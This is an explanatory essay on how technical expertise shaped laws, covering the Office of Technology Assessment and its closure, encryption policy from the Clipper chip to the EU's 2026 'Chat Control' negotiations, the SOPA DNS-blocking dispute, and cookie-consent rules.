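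Warner had a reasonable complaint about Carter's paper. As a background paper, it had no advisory panel and did not need the board's approval. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that Gibbons could spend without asking the board. Warner also thought all three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defense, and one of them had publicly opposed the program. The office's most controversial publication thus lacked the safeguards that made the office credible, and many readers took Carter's opinion for the office's official view. Even so, the episode is often told as proof of the office's independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), for example, treats it as the test of the trust that Gibbons had built.

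Carter's judgment held up well on the substance. Peter Sharfman, who managed the office's security program, said in 1988 that even the Pentagon's missile-defense organization would by then agree with Carter's main findings. The office's full assessment of 1985 was more balanced but hardly more encouraging for supporters, and a third report in 1988 concluded that the system would at best stop a modest fraction of incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats used that report to argue for scaling back the program. Republicans such as Jesse Helms accused the office of being obsessed with proving Reagan wrong.

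### Did the reports change laws?

Amo Houghton, a New York Republican and the last board chairman of the Office of Technology Assessment, said in its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) that one study of climate change had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. He did not say whether any of those bills changed as a result. In surveys, most congressional staff called the office's reports useful, but this does not show an effect on law either. Bimber, quoted in The New Atlantis, held that the office "did not swing votes or change public opinion in a visible way" and mostly helped committees frame issues.

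One of the clearest links between a report by the office and a law involves the polygraph, or lie detector. In 1983 a congressional committee asked the office to review the research on it. The analysts found no scientific support for using polygraphs to screen employees for security. In criminal investigations the tests detected lies better than chance, but their error rates could be significant.

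Five years later Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act. It bars most private employers from screening job applicants with lie detectors but lets them test employees while investigating a specific theft or similar loss. The law is stricter than earlier rules, and it distinguishes screening from investigation as the research did. Congress exempted government employers, although the finding about security screening applied to them at least as much. The evidence probably influenced the law's direction and part of its scope, but the exemptions were political.

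In other cases the office's work pointed toward less regulation. In the 1980s electric utilities were regulated monopolies, and most of them told John Dingell, who chaired the House energy committee, that competition would make the industry fall apart. The office concluded that competition was technically workable if Congress introduced it carefully. Peter Blair, who ran the office's energy program and later wrote its history, recalled in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that Dingell was particularly grateful, and that the industry did move toward competition. The established companies had been defending strict rules that protected them, so independent analysis weakened their argument and made a looser law easier to pass. Blair was describing his own program's success, though, and a few utilities had been pushing for competition anyway.

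Blair also describes the office's help with technical fit. When committees were working on the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, aides from both parties asked the office's analysts to model how particular provisions would affect particular states. Such help is hard to trace, because quietly correcting a provision before a vote leaves little evidence that it was ever wrong.

Biotechnology provides no comparable case. The office studied genetic engineering, and Blair counts biotechnology among the subjects it took up early. But bills to control recombinant DNA research failed in the late 1970s and Congress never passed such a law, so there was no statute for the reports to help tighten or repair. The reports may have helped convince members that older laws were enough. A former staff member told The New Atlantis that inaction was sometimes a "salutary effect" of the office's work. The same article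 lists reports that correspond to enacted laws, and none are on biotechnology. A 1994 report on network security, however, did enter an ongoing dispute over encryption.

These cases are few, and admirers of the office chose most of them, but they suggest that in-house expertise did not inherently favor strict or lenient regulation. The polygraph research supported a stricter law and the electricity study a looser one because their technical findings differed.

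### Three explanations for the closure

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 for the first time in four decades. The new majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and it stopped funding the office, which closed on September 29, 1995. Historians and former staff still disagree about why Congress ended its funding.

Some see the office's closure as a partisan attack on inconvenient experts. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) says Congress "killed off" the office "over a political grudge". People who hold this view point to the missile-defense reports and to conservatives' memories of Kennedy's chairmanship. Newt Gingrich, the new House Speaker, called the office "a staff-driven bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats". According to The New Atlantis, many leading Republicans thought the office too liberal but rarely said so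 in public.

Old quarrels with the office do not easily explain its closure, because the Republicans who knew it best defended it, including two who had criticized it. Hatch had opposed Peterson's list and had asked the Senate Ethics Committee to look into Carter's paper. Ted Stevens of Alaska had warned in 1984 that taking on such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office. Yet in 1995 both men fought to save it, as did Houghton and the rest of the board.

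The official reason for closing the office was to save money. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, said the office duplicated work that other agencies could do, but he conceded in the same debate, "I admit OTA has done a good job." Closing it saved only about $20 million a year, but it let the new majority say that it had abolished an entire agency. Saving money does not fully explain the choice, because members could have kept a cheaper version. Houghton proposed cutting the budget by about a third and moving the work into the Congressional Research Service. The House agreed to a transfer, with votes from both parties, as Sternberg reported in *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress*. The Senate's appropriations committee refused, saying a merger would harm the research service, and the final bill paid only for an orderly shutdown.

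Blair thinks the office's main weakness was that too few members used it. It worked for committee chairs, many of whom lost their positions after the election, and the large class of new members had barely heard of it. He also blames the appeal of a symbolic cut and the slow pace of the reports, and he doubts that the missile-defense papers were decisive. One Senate aide told the journal Science in the 1990s that the reports were "redundant and irrelevant to the decisions that members have to make". Robert Walker, the new chairman of the House science committee, thought the analysts had no feel for the "legislative rhythm". Former staff reply that they worked on slow-moving problems that would come up in one Congress after another.

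The strategy of neutrality that Bimber describes helps explain this lack of support. The office had avoided making enemies by not taking positions, which also left it with few allies who needed it. Kunkle, writing while the office's fate was still undecided, quoted a warning that an office that avoided controversy "risks becoming invisible". The office's old opponents also had less reason to hold back once they had a majority.

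Members' desire for a visible budget cut best explains why the office was in danger in 1995. It had few users, which explains why it was closed when larger agencies survived with reductions. Partisan distrust probably lost it some votes, but it is difficult to say how many, because members had good reason to say publicly that they were voting to save money.

### What happened after 1995

Comparing the technology laws that Congress passed before and after the closure cannot isolate the effect of technical advice, because too much else changed at once. Congress also cut committee staff and about a quarter of the workforce of the General Accounting Office, its auditing agency, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The House abolished its legislative service organizations, through which groups of members had shared staff. The Office of Technology Assessment had 143 staff, and the other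 changes removed many more people who read bills, questioned agencies and drafted amendments.

The election that led to the office's closure also replaced many legislators. Republicans generally wanted less regulation than the Democrats they displaced, so looser technology laws after 1995 would be unsurprising even if the office had stayed open. The office's advice also continued after it closed. Its analysts finished more than 30 reports for committees, and about fifty of its former staff went to the National Academies, which for a while did more studies for Congress.

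Laws also take years to write. The Telecommunications Act, the first major overhaul of US communications law since 1934, became law in February 1996, four months after the office closed, but both chambers had passed their versions the previous summer, while the office was still open.

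## Encryption laws, from 1993 to 2026

When Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, it was two years into a dispute over encryption. Legislatures in the United States, Australia and Europe have returned to the dispute since then. Cryptographers put their objections in writing nearly every time, so there is a fairly good record of what lawmakers heard before they acted.

### How police access would work

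Many companies hold the keys to their customers' encrypted messages, and a court can order them to hand the messages over. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages it relays.

Two phones can agree on a secret key even if the company carrying their messages sees everything they send. In a simplified example, the numbers 5 and 23 are public. The first phone secretly picks 7, raises 5 to the power 7, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The second secretly picks 3, does the same calculation with it and sends 10. The first phone then raises 10 to the power 7, and the second raises 17 to the power 3. When each divides its result by 23, both get the remainder 14, which is their shared key. The company saw 17 and 10 but never 7, 3 or 14. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret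 numbers from the public ones with today's computers. Signal and WhatsApp use a modern variant of this method, change the key for every message and delete the old ones.

Governments have proposed two main ways to read or check encrypted messages. Under key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of each key for police with a warrant. Under client-side scanning, software on the phone checks a message before encrypting it. To find known images of child abuse, the software computes a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that barely changes when someone crops or resizes a picture, and compares it with a list of hashes of known images. To find new images or grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child, the software needs a trained classifier, which estimates how likely a message is to contain either.

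Most security researchers think nobody can give police this access without also opening it to others. Fifteen of them, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two founders of modern cryptography, set out the reasons in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). A store of keys attracts spies and thieves. An app that now deletes each key would have to keep a way to decrypt old messages, so a single theft could expose years of them. The extra code makes mistakes more likely, and once one government has access, others will demand it.

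Attacks on wiretap systems have shown that the danger is real. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders switched on the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's network and listened to the calls of the prime minister and about a hundred other people. In 2024, US officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Although these systems tapped calls rather than storing encryption keys, governments had required or encouraged them for the same purpose, to give investigators access to private communications.

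Client-side scanning leaves the encryption itself alone, as its supporters often stress. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by 14 researchers, several of whom had also written the 2015 paper, argued that the user still loses the protection, because software the user does not control reads the message before it is encrypted. That year Apple announced a plan for such a scan, which would check photos on iPhones against known abuse images. Within two weeks, outsiders had extracted the fingerprinting program and produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

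### The Clipper chip and the wiretap law

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed putting key escrow into telephones. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had designed an encryption chip called Clipper. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each store half of it. With every call the chip transmitted a "law enforcement access field" containing the chip's serial number and a copy of the call's key, encrypted with the chip's key. Police with a warrant could get both halves of the chip's key from the agencies and decrypt the call.

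The receiving chip would not work unless the access field passed a test, because otherwise users could have left the field out. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, examined a device that used the system and reported in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that the test was too weak. The checksum, a number computed from the rest of the field to catch errors and forgeries, was only 16 bits long, with 65,536 possible values. Anyone could feed random fields to the device until one passed. Each attempt took 38 milliseconds, so finding a field that passed took about 42 minutes on average. The user could then use the NSA's strong encryption with a field that was useless to police.

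Blaze's attack took forty-two minutes, which the NSA pointed out was too long to wait before a phone call, but a user could wait that long before sending a file. The attack let users evade police surveillance but did not let strangers listen in, so it did not confirm the researchers' main fear. It did show how hard such systems are to design, since one outsider with access to the hardware found a flaw in a system built by some of the government's best cryptographers.

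Congress never voted on Clipper, a voluntary standard issued by the executive branch, and few people bought the phones. But in October 1994 it passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required phone companies to build networks that police could tap with a court order. The FBI had sought the law for years, and its House sponsor, Don Edwards of California, was a former FBI agent and a leading civil libertarian. The act does not require a phone company to decrypt a customer's call unless the company supplied the encryption and has the information to undo it. A company that offers end-to-end encryption does not have that information, so Congress had exempted such services from the decryption requirement before most people had heard of them.

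### Two reports and five committees

The Office of Technology Assessment published *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* in September 1994. The report offered options, as the office's reports usually did, but it also said that Congress should take part in encryption decisions that the executive branch had been making largely in private. If key escrow went ahead, Congress could consider placing some of the keys outside the executive branch and letting people sue over misuse.

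Congress had also commissioned a study from the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies. Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, led a committee of 16 that included cryptographers, a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the costs. The committee recommended that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption, and that the government loosen but not abolish its limits on exporting strong encryption. It considered aggressive promotion of escrow premature. It also proposed helping police agencies with new techniques and considering penalties for people who use encryption to commit federal crimes.

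The report was most useful on secrecy. Officials had often hinted that anyone who saw the classified evidence would agree with them, and legislators without clearances could check this only through the report. Thirteen of the 16 committee members obtained clearances and saw the evidence, and the committee concluded that the public could debate the matter reasonably without it.

A year later, five House committees rewrote the same bill in incompatible ways. Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, had introduced it to prohibit mandatory key escrow and lift controls on most encryption exports.

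| House committee | When in 1997 | What its version did |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | May | Barred mandatory escrow and loosened export limits |
| International Relations | July | Kept that approach |
| National Security | September | Let the president keep limiting exports (45–1) |
| Intelligence | September | Required products sold in the US from 2000 to give police immediate access with a court order |
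| Commerce | September | Rejected mandatory access 35–16 and proposed a center to help police with encryption |

These committees differed in whom they usually dealt with, but apparently not in technical training. The two that favored the agencies oversaw the military and the intelligence services, and their members heard regularly from the NSA. The Commerce Committee heard from software companies. Each committee tended to see the problem as its usual witnesses did, so government agencies, like industry, influenced how legislators framed it. Gerald Solomon, the chairman of the Rules Committee, supported mandatory access and kept the bill off the floor.

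Neither in-house nor commissioned expertise produced a law. In October 1996, five months after the research council's report, the administration went against its advice on escrow and offered easier export licenses to companies that promised to build in a way to recover keys. In January 2000 it dropped most export limits. The report had made the case for loosening them, but software companies had also lobbied hard, foreign rivals were selling strong encryption, and a federal appeals court had ruled against the controls. The reports helped most clearly by giving members who opposed mandatory access a respected authority with access to classified information. Because Congress deadlocked, Americans remained free to use any encryption they liked, but exporters waited two more years under the old restrictions.

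### The 2016 draft and the members with computing degrees

After a couple inspired by the Islamic State killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock one attacker's iPhone, saying that only Apple could unlock it. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew its request in March 2016 after an outside party unlocked the phone.

In April, Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a draft bill called the Compliance with Court Orders Act. The Brennan Center called it in effect a ban on end-to-end encryption. The bill would have required any company that received a court order, including device makers, software makers and communication services, to hand over the data "in an intelligible format" or give whatever technical help that required. App stores would have had to make sure that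 the products they distributed could comply. Another clause said that the bill did not authorize officials to require or prohibit any specific design. For end-to-end encrypted services, the two requirements conflicted, because a company could have handed over readable data only by changing its design.

This is a clear error of technical fit, but the senators may have known about it. Feinstein represented California, home to Apple and much of the industry that opposed her, so her view did not come from local industry. She and Burr led a committee that worked with the intelligence agencies, as had the House committee behind the strictest 1997 version. Support faded within weeks, and they never introduced the bill.

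Two House committees, Judiciary and Energy and Commerce, set up a bipartisan working group on encryption. The group met with police, intelligence officials, companies and cryptographers, and in December 2016 it reported that any measure that weakens encryption works against the national interest. It recommended that Congress help police make better use of data they could already get and examine whether police could legally hack devices. Goodlatte, who sponsored the 1997 bill, now chaired the Judiciary Committee, so the group was not neutral from the start. Even so, most of its members had no technical training, and they reached the cryptographers' conclusion after hearing all sides.

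Members with computing degrees had reached that view earlier. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, had both studied computer science. At a 2015 hearing that Hurd chaired, Lieu said that creating a way into encrypted data for "good guys" only was "technologically stupid". That June the two wrote to the FBI's director, urging him to stop asking for one. Their agreement across party lines is some evidence that their expertise mattered. So are their earlier careers, since Lieu had been an Air Force prosecutor and Hurd an undercover CIA officer, jobs that might have inclined them to side with the police. But Hurd had also worked for a cybersecurity firm, Lieu's district included technology companies, and two people are a tiny sample. Their training probably let them judge the technical claim without relying on a lobbyist or the FBI.

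The FBI also overstated how many phones it could not open. In 2017 it said that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 in a year. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted many of them more than once, and news reports put the real number between 1,000 and 2,000.

### Australia and Britain

In July 2017, Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, said that "the laws of mathematics are very commendable" but that the only law that applied in Australia was Australian law. People still quote the remark as proof of ignorance. The Assistance and Access Act, which Parliament passed in December 2018 under his successor, was more carefully worded than the remark. It lets agencies ask a company for technical help, order it to give help it can already give, or order it to build a new capability. It forbids any order that would make a company introduce a "systemic weakness".

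That prohibition addressed the researchers' main objection, but many of them were unsatisfied with its definition. Under the act, a weakness is systemic if it affects a whole class of technology, but not if a company introduces it selectively to target one person's device. Engineers replied that a tool built for one phone usually works on every phone of that model. The opposition Labor Party shared some of these worries and drafted amendments, but dropped them on the last sitting day of the year so that police would have the powers over Christmas. In the act's first years, agencies relied on voluntary requests and reported no orders to build a new capability, so the definition has had little testing.

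Britain passed its Online Safety Act in October 2023. The act lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material, including in private messages. Signal and WhatsApp said they would leave the country rather than weaken their encryption. In September 2023, shortly before the bill passed, the minister Stephen Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue such an order only where it was "technically feasible" and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy.

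The government presented this condition as an explanation of the bill and did not rewrite the power. Researchers who say no such technology can exist could read the condition as a promise never to use the power, while child-protection groups could read it as an invitation to invent the technology. Ministers had accepted the experts' view that the technology did not exist, but not that it never could. A separate British law, the Investigatory Powers Act, had no such public condition. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its end-to-end encrypted cloud backups from British users after the government reportedly used that law to secretly demand access.

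### The case for access

The police argue that courts have long been able to authorize house searches and phone taps, and that no company should be able to make evidence inaccessible to a judge. They add that officers cannot always rely on records of who contacted whom instead of the content of messages. In April 2024 the police chiefs of 32 European countries warned that end-to-end encryption would stop companies from seeing crimes on their own services and investigators from getting the evidence.

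The child-protection case rests on the fact that much of what the police know about abuse images comes from companies that scan their own services. US companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes cases to police around the world. The center received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, the year after Meta began encrypting Facebook Messenger end to end by default. Part of the drop came from a new way of grouping related reports, but the center also blamed encryption. Some of these reports involve a child who is still being abused, and people who were abused as children are harmed again each time the pictures circulate. When a company cannot see the images, the police may never learn of the abuse.

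Supporters also dispute the technical claims. ECLAG (2023), a European coalition of child-protection groups, called it a myth that client-side scanning breaks encryption, and another that searching for new abuse images would produce many false positives. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down abuse images, says that matching known images is effective, protects privacy and is already in use. Two senior British government cryptographers, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that engineers could probably make client-side scanning safe in many situations. They knew the researchers' objections in detail, so ignorance does not explain their disagreement.

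Opponents answer that police have other methods. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, and Europol later counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests. The operation targeted the whole network, but it did not require weakening ordinary people's phones. A similar hack would do little to find an abuser who uses WhatsApp and is unknown to the police.

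### The European proposal

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to search for child sexual abuse material, including in end-to-end encrypted messages. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control". At the request of the European Parliament's civil liberties committee, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) examined how the Commission had defined the problem and whether the measures were necessary and proportionate. It found that the technology for detecting new images and grooming was much less accurate than the technology for matching known images. In November 2023 Parliament took a position that protected end-to-end encryption and allowed searches only on a judge's order, for a limited time and as a last resort.

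The governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, had similar advice. The Council's legal service had warned in 2023 that general scanning would probably violate fundamental rights, and scientists had written to both institutions. The Council still took until November 2025 to agree on a position. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an article saying that the Council's position dropped the explicit obligation to scan but put pressure on companies to scan voluntarily.

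Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo already scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted, under temporary rules that exempt them from EU law on the confidentiality of communications. In July 2026 the EU voted to allow this to continue until April 3, 2028. The new rules expressly exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, as the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains.

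The permanent law is still under negotiation. In June, leaked papers published in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) showed the dispute narrowing to whether services may voluntarily scan everyone or must scan particular suspects. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted content. After talks in September, the Council presidency reported that it had no authority to accept Parliament's model. According to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), some governments opposed orders against specific users, while others opposed orders that led to indiscriminate scanning.

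On December 1, 2026, scientists published an open letter against the EU's latest "Chat Control" plans, the fifth of its kind since 2023. It had 594 signatories that day, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026), and more than 650 the next day. The scientists wrote that perceptual hashing was "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed" and that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent people. But they supported Parliament's plan to analyze only the messages of suspects whom a judicial authority has identified.

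Ambassadors of the member states were due to vote the next day on a new negotiating mandate. They met, but that afternoon Reuter (2026) reported no decision in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* and thought it far from certain that the talks would finish on December 8 as planned. Meanwhile, another leak had reopened the question of encryption. According to the German Bar Association, Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, proposed to delete the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association thought this could permit scanning on users' devices.

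### Ten million false alarms a day

Much of the scientists' objection concerns the number of false alarms. If companies scanned 10 billion messages a day with a detector that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent ones, they would get about 10 million false alarms daily. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

The share of alarms that would be real depends on how common abuse is among the messages. If one message in a million contains abuse, there are 10,000 such messages a day. A detector that catches 90 percent of them raises 9,000 correct alarms alongside the 10 million false ones, so about one alarm in 1,100 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to raise about 1,100 times fewer false alarms. Alvy (2026), in *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*, gives a simpler example,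 in which a 1 percent error rate produces a million false alarms from 100 million innocent items.

The false-alarm argument is much weaker against the matching of known images. Hany Farid, who helped develop Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the most widely used matching tool, has put its error rate at about one in 50 billion. On 10 billion images a day, that is one false alarm every five days. Even if the scientists are right that the tools are worse than advertised, and the true rate is a thousand times higher, there would be 200 false alarms a day, which reviewers could handle. The stronger objections to matching are that people can fool it on purpose and that on an encrypted service it requires software on every phone. The false-alarm argument is a serious objection to scanning for new images and grooming, which The Progressive Post reports current technology cannot do effectively at scale.

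It also explains why the scientists accept searches of suspects. If a judge approved searches of 10,000 people who each send 100 messages a day, and one in a thousand of those messages was abusive, the same detector would raise about 900 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so nearly half the alarms would be correct.

### Do lawmakers misunderstand the researchers?

Lawmakers may override researchers because they misunderstand them or because they weigh the harms differently, and the record has some evidence of both. We would expect lawmakers who misunderstand to dispute the technical facts and change their minds after a good explanation, and those who weigh the harms differently to accept the facts and still want scanning.

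Turnbull's remark and the contradiction in the Burr-Feinstein draft look like misunderstanding. So does the 2023 reply to the scientists' first letter from Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible for the European proposal. Troncoso and Preneel (2023), two of the letter's organizers, objected that she had answered "statements we never made" and had not dealt with the flaws they described. They may not have been impartial about a reply to their own letter, but a politician who understood the objection and gave more weight to children's safety could have said so.

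The governments' recent behavior seems to reflect a different weighing of harms more than a misunderstanding of the technology. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language digest by the anoni.net community, summarizes a German diplomatic cable of November 18. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming. Others would allow scanning only for known and new images, and some only for known images. The technology's accuracy varies greatly across these three categories, so the negotiators evidently know the distinction. France's representative described giving up the scanning of encrypted content as a concession to Parliament, which suggests that France knew what it was giving up and still wanted it. Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that a Spanish group had found on TikTok, which shows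 how much material is in circulation but does not answer the objection about errors.

The changes to encryption proposals after expert criticism fit the view that ignorance makes rules too strict better than the history of genetic engineering does, because each one loosened a demand. Burr and Feinstein dropped their draft, Australia added its ban on systemic weaknesses, British ministers promised to wait for workable technology, and the Council gave up compulsory scanning. But companies that threatened to leave a country wanted the same changes as the cryptographers, and lawmakers may have been responding to the threat. Most sponsors also kept their goal after giving up the impossible part, as one would expect if they had understood the criticism and still disagreed.

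Some of what the researchers say also lies outside their specialty. Their December 2026 letter warned that undemocratic governments could use a scanning system to search for political jokes. Cryptographers can show that this would be technically easy, since it taklittle more than a new list of images. But a legislator may know as much as they do about whether a particular government would do it and whether courts would stop it.

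## Internet and privacy laws, from 2011 to 2026

In 2011, engineers who had helped build the internet's address system told Congress that an anti-piracy bill would undermine the system's security. In January 2012, the House and the Senate both shelved their bills. The engineers' argument was probably only part of the reason, though campaigners remember the outcome as a victory for people who understood the internet over politicians who did not.

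### How the Stop Online Piracy Act would have worked

Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in October 2011. He wanted to act against foreign websites that sold pirated films or counterfeit medicines to Americans, because US courts usually cannot reach their owners. Under the bill, the Justice Department could have asked a court to cut such a site off from payment processors, advertising networks and search engines, and to make American internet providers block it. The Senate had a similar bill, the PROTECT IP Act.

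Providers would have blocked sites through the domain name system (DNS). Computers find each other by number, so when someone types senate.gov, the provider's DNS server looks up the name and returns a number such as 156.33.195.33. A blocked site would have stayed online at the same number, but the provider's server would have stopped returning it. Under the Senate bill, the server would have sent the user to a government notice instead.

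That substitution conflicted with DNSSEC, a security upgrade that the US government had promoted for more than a decade. DNSSEC is designed to stop criminals from sending someone who typed a bank's address to a fake site by giving their computer a false number. The owner of each name signs its record with a cryptographic key, and the user's software rejects any answer without a valid signature. Crocker, Dagon and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements* that a provider cannot sign for the owner, so the software would reject the government notice as a forgery. If the provider returned no answer, the software could not tell a court order from an attack. If programs accepted an unsigned answer whenever a signed one was missing, an attacker could fool them by causing the failure on purpose.

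The engineers also expected people to get around the filters. Anyone can switch to a different DNS server by changing one setting, and a pirate site could change that setting for its visitors automatically. When US authorities seized the address rojadirecta.com, the site's Spanish address soon drew about as much traffic as the seized one had. Users who switched to servers run by strangers would also be easier to defraud.

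The warning about DNSSEC mostly concerned the future. Crocker and colleagues conceded that few programs yet checked DNSSEC signatures, and the main web browsers still leave that job to DNS servers. Courts in Australia and much of Europe have since ordered providers to block pirate sites, often through DNS, which still works there.

### A committee without "nerds"

The House Judiciary Committee debated the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) for more than 12 hours in December 2011. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, member after member said they were not nerds. Mel Watt, a North Carolina Democrat who supported the bill, called himself "a pretty old-fashioned guy" who had not decided whether he wanted to use the latest technology. Dan Lungren, a California Republican, said he was no technical expert either, but he had spent three weeks meeting the interested parties and now opposed the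 bill because of concerns about DNSSEC, a security system for internet domain names. Jason Chaffetz of Utah said Congress was about to perform surgery on the internet without a doctor in the room.

Jim Sensenbrenner of Wisconsin complained that none of the six witnesses at the committee's hearing could address the DNSSEC problem. Washington Monthly reported that a colleague found Sensenbrenner typing letters on an IBM electric typewriter three years later. Members who knew little about the technology were thus on both sides. Watt reasoned by analogy with pawn shops, which police may search for stolen goods, while Lungren relied on security specialists who he thought had no stake in the outcome.

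Supporters cited experts too. Bob Goodlatte, the sponsor of the 1997 encryption bill, read aloud from a report by ITIF, a technology policy think tank, according to High Tech Forum's *SOPA Hearing DNS Filtering Discussion*. Howard Berman, a California Democrat, argued that Congress already accepted blocking to fight child pornography and malicious software. Darrell Issa, a California Republican and former electronics executive, offered an amendment to remove the DNS provision. The committee rejected it 22–12, according to eWeek's *House Defeats Amendment to Drop DNS Blocking From Stop Online Piracy Act*.

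### What stopped the bill

On January 13, 2012, Smith announced that he would remove DNS blocking after all. He credited "consultation with industry groups across the country", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Smith to Remove DNS Blocking from SOPA* (2012). A day earlier Patrick Leahy, the Senate bill's sponsor, had promised to study the issue, mentioning engineers and human rights groups. The White House then announced that it would not support a bill that "increases cybersecurity risk", as CircleID (2012) quoted it. Issa said House Majority Leader Eric Cantor had assured him that no anti-piracy bill would reach the floor without consensus.

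The mass protest came on January 18, five days after Smith's announcement. Wikipedia shut down its site for a day, and Google gathered at least 4.5 million petition signatures, according to the Pew Research Center. That morning, ProPublica counted 80 members of Congress for the bills and 31 against. By early the next day it counted 65 for and 101 against, with another 41 leaning against. No member had announced new support. Congress postponed both bills indefinitely.

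Smith dropped DNS blocking before the blackout, so the blackout cannot explain his decision. The engineers' argument cannot explain why the rest of the bill failed, since Crocker and colleagues supported the remedies that did not involve DNS. Their paper had also been public for seven months when the committee voted to keep DNS blocking. Pressure from companies, customers and the White House grew between that vote and Smith's reversal. ITIF (2012) thought most critics held "mistaken beliefs" about the bills and predicted that dropping DNS blocking would not satisfy them. The blackout showed that this prediction was right.

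Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, traced the SOPA-PIPA debate through 9,757 online stories. They found that small technology sites and advocacy groups spread expert criticism of the bills, which Hollywood, the recording industry and the US Chamber of Commerce supported, and that larger outlets then amplified this criticism. They doubted that the pattern would carry over to other issues, because this one interested technically skilled people and because blocking a bill in Congress is easier than passing one. Expertise made the opposition's complaint credible, but members acted on it because of pressure from companies and voters.

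In September 2026, two of SOPA's leading opponents on the committee introduced site-blocking bills. The bill from Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, would leave the choice of technical method to providers, according to *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from her office. Issa's bill also leaves the method open, but it covers virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another server and so get around a provider's block. Lofgren's bill exempts companies that offer only VPNs, as Van der Sar explained in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*. Both sponsors evidently learned the technical lesson of 2011, but they still disagree about how many lawful users a block may burden. Trendacosta (2026), in *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill’s Name*, objects to all such bills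 on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, because she expects them to encourage censorship and the blocking of lawful sites, an objection that better technical fit does not remove.

### Cookies and consent

A cookie is a short text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads back later, for example to remember a shopping cart. Advertisers also use cookies to follow people between sites. When a news site carries an advertisement, the reader's browser fetches it from the advertising network's server, which can store a cookie containing a number such as 48213. If the reader then visits a shoe shop's site that uses the same network, the browser sends 48213 back, and the network learns that one person visited both sites. After enough visits, the network has a detailed profile of the person, often without knowing their name.

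A law can require sites to ask before tracking users (opt-in) or let them track until the user objects (opt-out). The European Union chose opt-in. Its 2009 amendment to the ePrivacy Directive, which member states had to apply from 2011, required consent before a site stored or read information on a user's device, unless this was strictly necessary to provide a service the user had requested. The EU's general data protection law tightened the definition of consent in 2018, and a year later the Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box did not count.

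The rule was a poor technical fit because it made every site ask for consent separately. A site that only counted its visitors often needed the same banner as one that shared data with hundreds of companies. People had no time to study the details. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor had estimated in 2008 that an American who read the privacy policy of every site they visited would spend about 200 hours a year on it.

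The design of a consent banner affected visitors' answers more than their opinions of tracking did. Christine Utz and colleagues tested banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website and concluded in 2019 that fewer than 0.1 percent would agree to tracking by other companies if sites preselected nothing and asked about each purpose. Midas Nouwens and colleagues found in 2020 that 11.8 percent of the banners they examined on popular British sites met minimal legal requirements. In a small experiment, moving the "reject" button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

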